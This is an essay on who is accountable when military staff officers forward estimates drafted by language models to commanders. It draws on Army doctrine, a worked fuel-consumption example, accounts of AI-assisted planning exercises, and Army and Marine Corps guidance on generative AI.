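# Accountability of staff officers who forward machine-drafted estimates to commanders

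## What is a staff estimate, and who answers for it?

A staff estimate is an assessment that a military staff officer prepares to help a commander decide what to do. It covers one field, such as intelligence, personnel or supply, and normally ends in a recommendation. Staff officers advise commanders and draw up plans without holding command, and armies expect them to take responsibility for the work they submit. Language models now draft parts of this work, so someone has to answer when a machine-drafted estimate proves wrong. To identify that person, we first need to know who answers for an estimate that people wrote.

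Take a brigade that is about to attack, and a logistics officer who must tell its commander how long the fuel will last. The numbers here are invented, but the arithmetic is typical. The brigade holds 120,000 gallons. It burns 40,000 gallons a day in the attack, and convoys should bring up 10,000 a day. The stock shrinks by the difference:

$$\text{days of fuel} = \frac{\text{stock}}{\text{daily use} - \text{daily resupply}} = \frac{120{,}000}{40{,}000 - 10{,}000} = 4$$

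If the brigade needs four days to reach its objective, the officer can report that the fuel will just last. But if the convoys don't get through, the same stock will last three days and the brigade will stop a day short.

Anyone can do the division, so the officer contributes mainly by judging the inputs: whether the stock count is from this morning or last week, whether the 40,000 figure comes from driving on roads or fighting across fields, and how likely the convoys are to arrive. The U.S. Army's command and control manual, *ADP 6-0* (2019), places fuel consumption in the "science of war", the part that people can reduce to calculations and tables, as opposed to the art of judging an uncertain enemy. That makes a fuel figure easier to check than a guess about enemy intentions, but somebody still has to check it, because the commander can't tell from "four days" alone whether the consumption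 rate behind it is right.

### The staff around the commander

The commander is the only person with the legal authority to give orders to the unit and enforce them. A staff exists because one person cannot gather and make sense of all the information that a large unit's decisions depend on. A chief of staff runs the staff day to day, except in brigades and battalions, where an executive officer does.

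The staff sections sit below the chief of staff, and each covers one field. The U.S. Army's *FM 6-0* (2014), a field manual on staffs that the Army replaced in 2022, numbers them: 1 for personnel, 2 for intelligence, 3 for operations, 4 for logistics, and so on. The number follows a G in units under a general and an S in smaller units, so the fuel officer in the example works in the brigade's S-4 section. A principal staff officer heads each section, and other officers and experienced sergeants work under that officer.

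Because of this layering, the person who sends an estimate to the commander often did not write it, and this was true long before software could draft one. In the U.S. Army's 1997 manual FM 101-5, *Staff Organization and Operations*, the head of a section often names an "action officer" to prepare a piece of work and settle it with the other sections. The forwarding officer, meaning the staff officer who sends the product to the commander under their own name or their section's, may have written none of it. Commanders also issue work that others wrote. ADP 6-0 quotes the British field marshal William Slim, who recalled that dozens of operation orders went out in his name during the war and that he wrote only the paragraph stating his intention.

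Staff work feeds into a formal planning method, the military decision-making process, which has seven steps:

1. The headquarters receives a mission.
2. The staff analyses it, establishing what the unit must do and what it has to do it with.
3. The staff develops several courses of action, each one a possible way to carry out the mission.
4. The staff tests each course of action, usually in a war game.
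5. The staff compares the results.
6. The commander approves one course of action.
7. The staff writes the order.

The method is slow but still standard. ADP 6-0 accepts that commanders short of time will rely more on experience and intuition. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a January 2026 lessons-learned paper on large-scale combat operations (LSCO), urges division staffs to keep planning with current doctrinal processes. It also reports that divisions struggle to man their planning cells and to understand what each cell is for. A section that is short of people and has an estimate due has an obvious reason to want a drafting tool.

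### What the estimate contains

The fuel calculation enters this process early, during mission analysis. Army doctrine calls the product a running estimate because the section keeps updating it. Its purpose is to judge whether the current operation is going as the commander intended and whether the unit can support the operations planned next.

Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues, in *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2*, a 2024 paper from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, reproduce the list of contents from the 2022 edition of FM 5-0, the Army's planning manual. Applied to the fuel case, it looks roughly like this:

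| Element of a running estimate | In the fuel case |
|---|---|
| Facts | 120,000 gallons on hand this morning |
| Assumptions | Convoys bring 10,000 gallons a day; the attack burns 40,000 |
| Friendly forces, down to two echelons below | Where each battalion and company is, what it is doing, and its combat power |
| Enemy activities and capabilities | Raiding parties can reach the supply road |
| Civil considerations | Refugees may block the same road |
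| Conclusions and recommendations, with risk | Fuel lasts four days; guard the convoys, or the attack stalls on day three |

Villanueva and colleagues care most about the last row, and they think staffs handle it badly. Sections brief commanders on percentages, vehicle counts and supply quantities, and believe they have given what the commander needs. Commanders then leave meetings unable to decide. The paper lists several causes, including junior staff who do not know the context of the operation, commanders who do not say what information they want, and standard templates that put conclusions and recommendations at the very end. Its evidence is trainers' observations at exercises, with no count of how often the problem occurs, so it supports calling the problem frequent but not giving a rate. Small Wars Journal (2025) republished the paper sixteen months later.

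Their remedy is to put the conclusion first. They compare an estimate to a sum. If 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, the commander needs the nine, and the staff should keep the two, the four and the three at hand and "show their work" when someone asks, so that others can verify it. This is sensible advice for a busy headquarters, but it puts more responsibility on the forwarding officer, because a commander who sees only the nine cannot tell whether one of the numbers behind it is wrong.

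Course-of-action analysis also accounts for how the enemy might respond. Suppose the brigade can attack by a northern route that takes four days or by a southern one that takes three but crosses a river. Both are feasible on the first calculation. Officers then play out the enemy's likely responses in a war game. If the enemy destroys the bridge, the detour adds a day and the southern route uses all the fuel. If the enemy raids the supply road, resupply stops and the northern route fails on the third day. The war game replaces the single figure of four days with several, each tied to a possible enemy action.

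Each staff section then adds those results to its estimate. In the FM 5-0 format, the section lists the courses of action the staff war-gamed and the enemy actions that matter to its field, scores each course against criteria that all sections share, and recommends the one its field can best support. The 1997 manual also warns that developing the courses of action must not bias the criteria used to judge them.

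An error in the inputs affects every later step. If the brigade actually burns 50,000 gallons a day, the fuel lasts three days even if every convoy arrives, and the northern route was never possible. The staff would not discover this in the war game, which tests the plan against the enemy but uses the same wrong rate in every turn.

### What doctrine makes the staff answer for

Army doctrine's strongest language on accountability is about the commander, which leaves open how much the staff must answer for. It still seems natural that the logistics officer should answer for a wrong rate.

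Responsibility is the duty to see that something is done properly, and a person can hold it before anything goes wrong. Accountability is the requirement to explain one's conduct to a superior or a tribunal and to bear the consequences. The 1997 manual draws a similar distinction but defines both words only for commanders. It defines responsibility as the legal and ethical obligation a commander assumes for a unit's actions and failures, and accountability as the requirement to answer to a superior, and ultimately to the American people, for the use of delegated authority and resources.

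The same manual states that ultimate authority, responsibility and accountability rest "wholly with the commander". The commander is responsible for everything the staff does or fails to do, and cannot delegate that responsibility. Read alone, these lines would mean that the logistics officer is accountable for nothing.

Yet the manual makes coordinating staff officers, who head the main sections, "directly accountable" to the chief of staff. Through the chief of staff, they are collectively accountable for all the commander's responsibilities, except any area the commander chooses to control personally. They must give "timely and accurate recommendations". A staff officer must know the correct answer rather than guess, have the moral courage to admit not knowing, and bring the commander the right information even when it is unwelcome.

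The two sets of statements are consistent because the commander and the staff officer answer to different people. The commander answers to the next higher headquarters and the public, and cannot reduce that responsibility by blaming the staff. The staff officer answers to the chief of staff and, through the chief, to the commander. The word "ultimate" means that the commander is last in this line of accountability, and the people earlier in it remain accountable.

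The Army has since replaced this manual, and the later texts include less about the staff's own accountability. The 2014 manual keeps the rule that commanders are responsible for all their staffs do or fail to do, but its general paragraphs on staff duties and coordinating staff officers do not repeat the sentence about accountability to the chief of staff. Section heads "advise, plan, and coordinate", and the chief of staff coordinates and directs their work. The passage on staff characteristics also replaces the instruction to know and not guess with a description of critical thinking, in which staff officers determine whether there is adequate justification for accepting a conclusion as true. This standard is arguably more useful for an officer reviewing a draft by another person or a machine, because it requires the officer to check what supports the text and not only whether they know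 the answer.

ADP 6-0 makes subordinates in general accountable to their commanders for how they use delegated authority, while commanders remain "solely responsible and accountable" for the actions taken under it. Under the manual, the people to whom a commander may delegate include members of the staff. It also describes commanders as having greater legal and ethical responsibilities than leaders of similar rank in staff posts, which implies that staff officers have some.

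That rule can reasonably be read to cover estimates, but only by inference. Under the 2014 manual, a commander who assigns a staff member a task also delegates the authority needed to accomplish it. Preparing an estimate is such a task. On this reading, a logistics officer who reports four days of fuel has used delegated authority to prepare the estimate, even though the officer only gave advice, and is accountable to the commander for how the work was done. This inference combines sentences from two manuals, whereas in 1997 a single sentence was enough to establish that accountability.

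The 2022 revision also split the material between two books. According to the U.S. Army's announcement of the new editions, *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*, the doctrine writers moved the decision-making process and running estimates from FM 6-0 to FM 5-0. FM 6-0 kept a warning about neglected estimates. In 1997 the stated danger was errors or omissions in developing a course of action. The 2022 wording, which Villanueva and colleagues quote, extends the danger to flawed plans and bad decisions, but it does not name anyone who answers for the harm. Work on FM 5-0 has continued since then. In *FM 5-0 Writing Team Talks* (2025), an episode of the Army podcast Breaking Doctrine, the manual's writers discussed when to use the full planning process or a quicker one, and changes to the format of orders.

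ADP 6-0 takes its definition of command from Joint Publication 1, part of the joint doctrine that covers all the US services. It defines command as the authority a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment, which leaves the staff no share of command. ADP 6-0 also quotes the German army's 1935 field service regulation, which told commanders to allow subordinates freedom of action but never to surrender decisions for which the commander alone is responsible. Neither text settles what an adviser is accountable for when the advice is bad.

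An August 2025 article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, observed that ADP 6-0 still centres on the commander, although officers and sergeants outside command also give guidance and direct other people's work. Doctrine therefore does make staff officers answerable, though less firmly than military habit suggests. The 1997 text stated this outright, while the later ones mostly leave readers to infer it from general rules about subordinates.

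### Completed staff work

Much of the expectation comes from a professional norm that officers call completed staff work. A staff officer should hand over a finished product that the chief or commander has only to approve or reject. Before doing so, the officer should ask whether, as chief, they would sign the paper and stake their professional reputation on its being right. If they would not, they should rework it.

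The text dates from the Second World War, and its origin is disputed. Some copies credit the office of the US Army's Provost Marshal General, and others credit a Canadian brigadier. Both parts of the idea reached formal doctrine. Under the 1997 manual, staff officers present recommendations so that the commander need only approve or disapprove them, and they prepare a product for a superior as if they were going to sign or brief it themselves. The passage on staff characteristics in the 2014 manual has no equivalent of the second instruction.

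The test is whether an officer is willing to sign the paper, so it carries over easily to machine drafts. A section head who forwards a captain's fuel estimate must be willing to sign it, and the same would apply to an estimate from a language model. The test gives less guidance on how to decide whether to sign. An officer can feel ready to stake a reputation on a page that reads well, and the test doesn't specify which sources to consult or which figures to recalculate.

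A finished estimate can also be hard to check. Completed staff work favors a clean page with one recommendation, which hides inputs such as the consumption rate. Villanueva and colleagues, by contrast, demand that staffs be able to show their work. An estimate probably needs both a conclusion the commander can act on and the inputs behind it, in a form that another officer can test.

### The decision and the advice

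Suppose the brigade's logistics officer reports that the fuel will last four days if the convoys get through and three if they do not, and that enemy raiders can reach the road. The commander attacks anyway, the raiders cut the road, and the brigade stalls. The commander answers for that result because the advice was sound, the officer had reported the risk, and the commander chose to accept it.

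Suppose the officer reports "four days" and leaves out the convoys, or uses a consumption rate from a peacetime road march. If the brigade stalls, the commander still answers to the division, because the commander is responsible for what the staff does or fails to do. That does not excuse the officer, who is accountable for leaving out what the commander needed to know, or for relying on a number that a competent logistics officer would have questioned.

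The commander answers for the decision, and the staff officer for the quality of the advice, judged by what the officer knew, could have checked, and told the commander at the time. A bad outcome alone does not show that the advice was bad. Even a fuel convoy with a strong escort on a quiet road sometimes fails to arrive. An officer who checked the road reports, stated the assumption that the convoy would arrive, and named the risk has done the job even if the tanks run out of fuel.

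## How does a language model draft an estimate, and where do errors enter?

A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. When a staff section uses one to draft an estimate, the model's writing is one step in a longer process. Someone supplies documents or a recording, software picks out the relevant passages, an officer types a request, the model returns a draft, people edit it, and someone briefs the result to the commander. An error can enter at any of these steps, and the forwarding officer may have seen only the editing and the briefing.

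Here is a case with invented figures. A brigade has 90,000 gallons of fuel and is about to attack. Its logistics section asks a language model how long the fuel will last, and gets back a tidy paragraph with the answer 72 hours, since 90,000 gallons at 30,000 a day is three days' worth. The next convoy arrives at hour 60, so the brigade seems to have 12 hours to spare. But 30,000 gallons a day is what this brigade burns on a road march. In an attack it burns 45,000:

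$$\frac{90{,}000}{45{,}000} \times 24 = 48 \text{ hours}$$

The brigade runs out of fuel at hour 48, and the convoy arrives at hour 60. The brigade can't move for those 12 hours and would have needed another 22,500 gallons to keep attacking.

The stock figure and the division in the draft are both correct, so a reviewer who repeats the calculation will get 72 hours and approve the draft.

### From the source files to the briefing

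A draft starts from orders, status reports, spreadsheets, and sometimes a transcript of officers talking. This material can be out of date or false before any software processes it. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recalls that American units in Vietnam inflated enemy casualty figures to please their superiors, and the headquarters that planned with those figures had no way to correct for them. In the fuel case, someone may have counted the 90,000 gallons yesterday, which a reviewer can notice only if the draft gives the time of the count. A transcript may also record a unit number wrongly, which puts the wrong unit in a written order, though an officer who was in the room has a fair chance of spotting the error.

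Many tools then search the files and copy only the passages they rank as most relevant into the model's input. This step, called retrieval, is the most likely source of the fuel mistake. A search for "fuel consumption" finds the road-march table but misses the attack table, which is in another file or ranks too low. If the draft links the figure to its source, the reviewer can open the table and read its title. Without the link, the reviewer can't tell from the draft which table the 30,000 came from. If the search misses a document altogether, nothing in the draft shows the omission.

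The model next receives a prompt, a set of written instructions, along with the retrieved material. Few military prompts are public, but *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) prints its prompt in full. Goecks and Waytowich, of the Army Research Laboratory, used GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, to generate courses of action for a battle in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. The prompt contained the mission, a description of the terrain, short excerpts of doctrine, and a list of each unit's type, side and position. It also contained a template that required the model to give every friendly unit a command and explain why the plan was feasible within the limits of time, space and resources.

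The template asks for a passage on why resources suffice, so a model that follows it will write one even though the unit list had no entries for fuel or ammunition. An officer reviewing the finished page without seeing the prompt could easily take that passage as evidence that someone had checked the supplies.

The model can then add errors of its own as it writes the draft. It may produce a fabrication, meaning plausible content with no basis in the sources. It may also get a sum wrong if it predicts the digits of the answer instead of running a calculation.

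Human edits come next and can introduce more errors. If an officer corrects 72 hours to 48 in the conclusion but forgets the timeline in the annex, the estimate becomes inconsistent, and a subordinate unit may plan from the uncorrected timeline. Finally, someone briefs the commander, who may hear "fuel lasts three days" without the consumption rate, which stays in the backup slides.

The fuel case can go wrong in five ways, which call for different checks:

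| Kind of error | In the fuel case | How a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | The draft names a refuelling point that does not exist | Look for it in the division's order |
| Wrong arithmetic | 90,000 ÷ 30,000 comes out as four days | Redo the division |
| Stale data | The 90,000 gallons is yesterday's count | Look for the time of the count, or call the fuel point |
| Omission | The draft leaves out enemy raiders on the convoy's road | Ask the intelligence section, because the page contains no clue |
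| Unstated assumption | The 30,000 figure holds only for driving on roads | Trace the rate to its table |

Close reading works best for the errors in the top two rows, because those mistakes appear in the draft. To catch the others, the reviewer has to find information that the draft doesn't contain.

There is a partial way around this, because a reviewer can test a conclusion without knowing the right input. The 90,000 gallons must last until hour 60, so the brigade can afford to burn at most

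$$\frac{90{,}000}{60} \times 24 = 36{,}000 \text{ gallons a day}$$

which is only 20 percent above the drafted rate. An officer who works this out will ask whether an attack might burn a fifth more fuel than the draft allows, and a competent logistics officer knows that it might. This takes a minute, but only someone who already distrusts the 72 hours is likely to do it.

### A brigade that drafted its orders with AI

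The most detailed first-hand account of this process comes from Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, three captains on the staff of the 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division. Their brigade took AI tools to the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where the Army puts brigades through simulated combat. The captains described the experience in April 2026 for the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point.

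The staff produced three complete brigade orders, each in about 23 hours. An Army headquarters is supposed to use no more than a third of the available planning time and leave the rest to its subordinate units, so an order that takes 23 hours to write suits an operation about three days away. The captains say most brigade staffs are considerably slower under the pressure of a rotation.

They gave AI five jobs:

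- When the division's order arrived, a tool extracted the tasks, constraints, command relationships and deadlines. Within an hour the brigade had sent its battalions a complete warning order, the early notice that lets them start preparing.
- During mission analysis, a separate tool turned the documents into a structured working draft. Officers still validated the essential tasks and judged the assumptions and risks themselves.
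- In the twelfth hour of one planning cycle, the lead plans officer put on a headset and talked through a complex defense for twenty minutes, with the intelligence and fire support officers adding detail. Thirty minutes later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first-draft order in the Army's format. The captains think this use was the most consequential.
- Once the staff had settled the plan, a tool drafted warning orders and order paragraphs, built timelines, and produced first versions of the charts that synchronize the units.
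- The brigade's executive officer had a tool generate awkward questions, such as what happens to the artillery plan if the main attack breaks through thirty minutes early, and took them into a staff meeting.

The plans officer built the courses of action by hand, working at the map with the commander and the operations officer to fit them to the terrain, the enemy's positions and the commander's intent. The captains say this was because the step depends on tactical imagination and on how much risk the commander will accept, and because it determines what is decisive and where the brigade masses its strength. For similar reasons, nobody used AI to write the commander's intent, select the decisive operation, authorize fires, accept risk or sign orders.

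Working this way probably also made the drafts easier to review, although the captains don't say so. An officer who helped make the plan at the map knows what the order should contain and can recognize a paragraph that contradicts the plan.

Over the planning cycle, the staff found incorrect unit designations and inverted phase lines (lines on the map that units use to coordinate their movement) in the drafts. They also found control measures, the named lines and areas in an order, that sounded right but did not exist in the original order, and time and distance calculations that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains call this problem "hidden confidence" because the wrong paragraphs were as polished as the right ones. They warn that any one of these errors, if published and executed, could have led to fratricide or a missed linkup.

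The section chiefs caught the errors, and the captains credit training and a refusal to treat AI output as validated. This is encouraging, but the account has no error count, no comparison with a brigade working by hand, and no test with planted mistakes. The captains could list only the errors that somebody noticed. The account also has no numbers to support the claim that the tool extracted tasks with fewer errors than manual scanning.

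The list also includes only errors that can be checked against something, such as the division's order, the map or a distance table. It has no omissions or bad assumptions. The drafts may have had none, but these are also the errors a reviewer is least likely to find. The captains themselves would not let a brigade adopt the tools until it had set up version control and named a validator for each class of product.

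Conditions at Fort Polk also favored the software, which ran on an unclassified, connected network. The captains doubt that the same setup would work against an enemy who jams communications, and they want staffs to rehearse planning without it.

### When machines write the courses of action

The Air Force has tested software on the job that the brigade kept for people. In its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), held in Las Vegas at a unit of Nellis Air Force Base, software teams get about two weeks to build planning tools, which then compete with military crews.

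In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reported for the Air Force on a sprint in autumn 2025. The tools generated courses of action in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid. The human crews took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met that standard.

The comparison is less lopsided than it looks. Col. John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave most of these caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately stressed the crews and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews were used to classified systems with real performance data, but here they worked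 with unclassified approximations. The crews and the AI tools all got about 20 pages of briefing material, and the humans forgot or misremembered parts of it.

The winning company had prepared the material for its software by normalizing the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the narrative passages into a form the algorithm could process. In the fuel case, somebody would have decided at this stage which consumption rate to put in the table. The 97 percent therefore measures how well a tool plans after people have carefully prepared the inputs, which a staff section with an estimate due tonight may not have done.

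According to Ohlund, none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. His team counts 13 steps to an executable plan, and generating options is one of them. Controllers added the weather by hand. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the outputs as "80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, but Henley does not identify the best tool as a language model, so the result is weak evidence about how often language models hallucinate.

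An earlier sprint, in July 2025, gives a better idea of the errors. The task was to choose weapons for targets. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude told reporters that the tools produced ten options in roughly eight seconds, while the human staff produced three in about 16 minutes, but that some of the machine options would not have worked. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Claude described the mistakes as subtle, such as picking the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, which only a reviewer who knows sensors will notice.

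The Department of War's official summary of the same sprint, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), rated the software about as accurate as the humans. It also reported that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour, and that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. At 70 percent, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be invalid, and no staff could read all 6,000 to find them. One change could correct so many recommendations only because their errors had a common cause, which suggests that checking the algorithm's inputs and rules would find more errors than reading its recommendations one by one.

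*USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported that an Air Force follow-up in May 2026 again sped up decisions, with the data analysis still under way in July. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) described another sprint, reported in September, in which a Space Force member led a mixed crew.

A high score can also hide what a commander most needs to know. In the StarCraft experiment, Goecks and Waytowich ran each version of their system through 50 simulated battles. After two rounds of human feedback, the best version scored only 3.4 percent below a human expert, but it lost more friendly units than the expert and the other AI methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this was because their system gave each unit one command at the start, while the others could adjust throughout. The enemy mostly sat in fixed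 defensive positions. The total score shows neither the heavier losses nor the assumption that the enemy would not adapt. Gallitelli, who uses this system as a case study, argues more generally that morale, training, cohesion and the enemy's reaction decide battles and are hard to put into a number.

### Arithmetic, missing constraints and better models

The fuel draft divided correctly, but staffs in 2025 could not rely on a model to do even that. In late May of that year, the Army War College used Donovan, a planning assistant from Scale AI, in a week-long classified war game. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that when players asked for movement times, Donovan produced a guess from its data instead of calculating an answer. Its movement tables were even less reliable because it could not reason about geography.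 It also had too little memory to carry earlier exchanges forward unless users deliberately managed this, so an officer who corrected a figure could not count on the correction appearing in a later draft.

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes an exercise on July 18, 2025, in which officers on a course for theater army staffs asked Donovan, then running OpenAI's GPT-4o, for a plan for a Pacific scenario. The plan looked valid but ignored the limits on resources. The team built on it for thirty minutes before realizing that it could not work, and even then one member deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Because of the error, the team adjusted late and nearly lost the game.

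In the other exercise, on July 1, Army strategists wrote policy proposals for responding to a Chinese cyberattack. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, and neither did the proposals or Donovan's output. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent. One model in one exercise is weak support for that conclusion, particularly as the humans missed the same thing, and Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call their evidence anecdotal. The episode does illustrate how an omission gets through review. The reviewers and the model worked from the same incomplete scenario, so neither was in a position to correct the other.

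GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the models available in late 2026 are far stronger, so the May 2025 result does not show the present limits of the technology. Current models make fewer arithmetic mistakes, and with the right software they can write and run a short program to calculate a movement table. They are also better at detecting when a plan breaks a constraint in their instructions. Given both fuel tables, a current model would quite likely use the attack rate, or at least point out that the two tables differ.

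However, staffs do not automatically get these improvements. Wilcox and Pfaff found that Donovan's performance did not improve after the war game, because the program that paid for the licenses could not pay for further development. Access has widened since then. Richards and Arrington (2026) note in *The Machine Staff* that in August 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, added a version of ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. A forwarding officer now needs to know which model drafted an estimate and whether it could run calculations.

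Better models help much less with bad inputs. If the files hold only the road-march table, a model can at most warn that the rate may not fit an attack. If yesterday's stock count carries no date, the model has no basis for a warning. As models improve, wrong sums and invented names should become rarer, and a larger share of the remaining errors will be stale data, gaps in the files and unrecorded assumptions. The average draft would be better, but the errors left for the reviewer would be the hardest to see.

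It's hard to say how far this shift has gone. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) points out that secrecy and commercial interests keep most evaluations of complete military planning systems out of public view.

### Drafting outside one's own field

Who asks for the draft also matters. In four of the five planning exercises that the Marine Corps Command and Staff College ran in its 2024–25 academic year, a small number of students had access to a language model tool. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), by a faculty member and a graduate of the college, draws on surveys and the vendor's usage records to study how the students used it.

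Students used the tool mostly in the early steps of planning, especially mission analysis. They also used it more when the exercise put them in an unfamiliar job. One Army artillery officer reported being much keener on it when playing a logistics or information planner than when working on artillery. In the year's last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own specialty, and those who consulted the tool often found its answers redundant.

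Using a model to learn the basics of a new field makes sense, and the students knew that language models hallucinate. But someone new to a field is less able to catch the model's errors. An artillery officer standing in as logistics planner is the person most likely to ask a model for the fuel estimate, and among the least likely to know that 30,000 gallons a day is a road-march figure. Chapa and Cantu did not measure errors, so this is an inference from who used the tool, but it fits other accounts. In a staff exercise described in Small Wars Journal, a model let a single officer with no expertise in fires or intelligence write guidance across several functions, while summaries that had rarely passed three pages grew to an average of 20.

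Chapa and Cantu instead want planning teams to compare their own analysis with AI output at set checkpoints throughout the process, including when they compare courses of action and assess risk. This is compatible with the 101st Airborne's practice of keeping AI out of course-of-action development if officers do their own analysis first and bring in the machine's version afterwards, as the brigade did with its list of awkward questions. The Pacific team at the War College started from the machine's plan and lost half an hour to it.

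### Estimates that update themselves

A person asked for the output in each of these trials, but newer systems produce it unprompted. MeriTalk dates the announcement of one such system, Agent Network, to June 25, 2026. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European commands, using software from Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra. In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials describe AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders within seconds.

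The department says that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. It promises testing and oversight, but its announcement included no results. It also did not specify which staff officer, if any, reads an option before the commander does. In the older process, the logistics officer at least requested the draft, read it and sent it on. If options go straight from the agents to the commander, there may be no forwarding officer. If a staff section reviews them first, it has to check a stream of options that no person helped make.

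Richards and Arrington think staffs should use AI first for the running estimate, because officers spend so much time keeping it current. They expect this to make staffs smaller. They would cut the part of a headquarters that produces information and leave the part that coordinates and answers for it largely intact. They also warn that a smaller staff is less able to absorb the loss of a section chief in a crisis.

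Continuously updating the fuel estimate would keep the stock figure from being a day old if the network reads the fuel points directly. But if the network takes its consumption rate from the road-march table, every update will still overstate how long the fuel will last, even though each new figure will look more current than the one before.

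## Whom do the written rules hold responsible?

American rules on generative AI mostly hold the user, the person who works with the tool, responsible. That is clear enough when one officer types a request, checks the answer and sends it on. On a staff, however, one person often types the request and another forwards the estimate, and the main American rules don't settle how the two share responsibility.

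### The Army memorandum

The rule for Army staffs is the U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), a memorandum that Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, signed in June of that year. It covers generative AI of every kind, and its main provisions for users are these:

- Users have "sole responsibility" for what they put into a tool and for accepting what comes out.
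- They are "not inherently responsible" for the output itself.
- They are responsible for any product or decision that the tool helped them make, and they should distrust and verify all output before using it.
- They should label any document that a tool helped to create, even in part, and use their judgment about adding a citation.

An officer can be responsible for accepting a model's output without being responsible for the output itself, because receiving a draft and deciding to use it are separate events. If the model invents a refuelling point, the officer has done nothing wrong by receiving that sentence, but becomes responsible by leaving it in the estimate.

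Drawing the line there is practical because the memorandum also discourages commands from banning these tools, and few officers would use one if they had to answer for every false sentence it generated. But under the rule, a team that accepts a plan takes on responsibility for it, so the officer at the Army War College who deferred to a bad plan because the machine had approved it would have no defense.

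In the fuel estimate, the distinction between input and output makes little difference to an officer who forwards the draft. If the officer uploaded only the road-march table, the mistake is in the input, and the officer was responsible for it from the start. If the officer uploaded both tables and the tool's search picked the wrong one, the mistake is in the output, and the officer is not responsible for it until accepting the draft. An officer who forwards "72 hours" has accepted the draft, so the distinction protects only officers who reject a bad one.

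"Sole responsibility" could mean only that the user can't blame the software, or it could mean that nobody else on the staff shares the responsibility, which would clear a section chief who forwards a captain's machine draft. The first meaning is more plausible, because Army doctrine makes commanders responsible for everything their staffs do and the memorandum assigns duties to developers and commands. The glossary defines "GenAI tool" and "use case" but not "System User", so it doesn't help determine who counts as one.

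The duty to verify is also imprecise. It applies to "all outputs", which taken literally means every sentence and figure, and there is no guidance on what counts as verifying one. It doesn't easily cover omissions. If the draft leaves out the enemy raiders, there is no output about them to verify, so only the broader responsibility for the finished product applies. The wording also leaves unclear how binding the duty is. Users "should" verify and "should" label, which sounds like advice, but in the same memorandum developers "should" be subject to existing law and policy, which can't be optional.

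The memorandum stays in effect until the Army supersedes it, rescinds it or absorbs it into a regulation, and the Army is supposed to review it by October 1 each year. There is no public sign that the Army has replaced it, although an internal replacement might not be public. Garciga signed a second memorandum, the U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025), which does not change the first. It requires system owners to keep prompts and AI-generated content as records. An investigator could use these records to establish what an officer asked and what the tool produced, but the memorandum does not require a record of who checked the output. Garciga conceded in Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025) that the federal government was "a little bit behind the curve" and had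 not updated its laws and policies for language models.

### What the Marine Corps changed

*United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) copies much of the Army's text, in places word for word. It drops "sole" and "not inherently responsible" but keeps the Army's idea, stated more clearly, that Marines are responsible once they have accepted a system's output. It also makes Marines "responsible for labeling" a document that a tool helped to create, which is firmer than the Army's rule that users "should label" it.

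The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (MARADMIN 018/26), a message sent to all Marines in January 2026, makes GenAI.mil their standard tool. It makes all personnel responsible for critically evaluating and verifying the tool's output before they use it for official purposes, and it makes "the user" accountable for any products derived from the system. The message keeps the usual distinction between responsibility and accountability.

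The two sentences also apply to different people. A section chief who forwards a captain's draft is using the output officially, so the chief must verify it even if the chief never logged in. But "the user" ordinarily means the captain, so on a strict reading the chief has to check the estimate and only the captain answers for it. The Marine Corps probably didn't intend this, and counting the chief as a user too makes more sense, but the text is ambiguous.

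The message replaced a 2024 U.S. Marine Corps message, *Communicating the Availability of Authorized NIPR and SIPR LLM Capabilities*, which required "sufficient human review" before anyone used a model's output. "Sufficient" was vague, but it implied that a review could be inadequate. The 2026 message has no equivalent wording.

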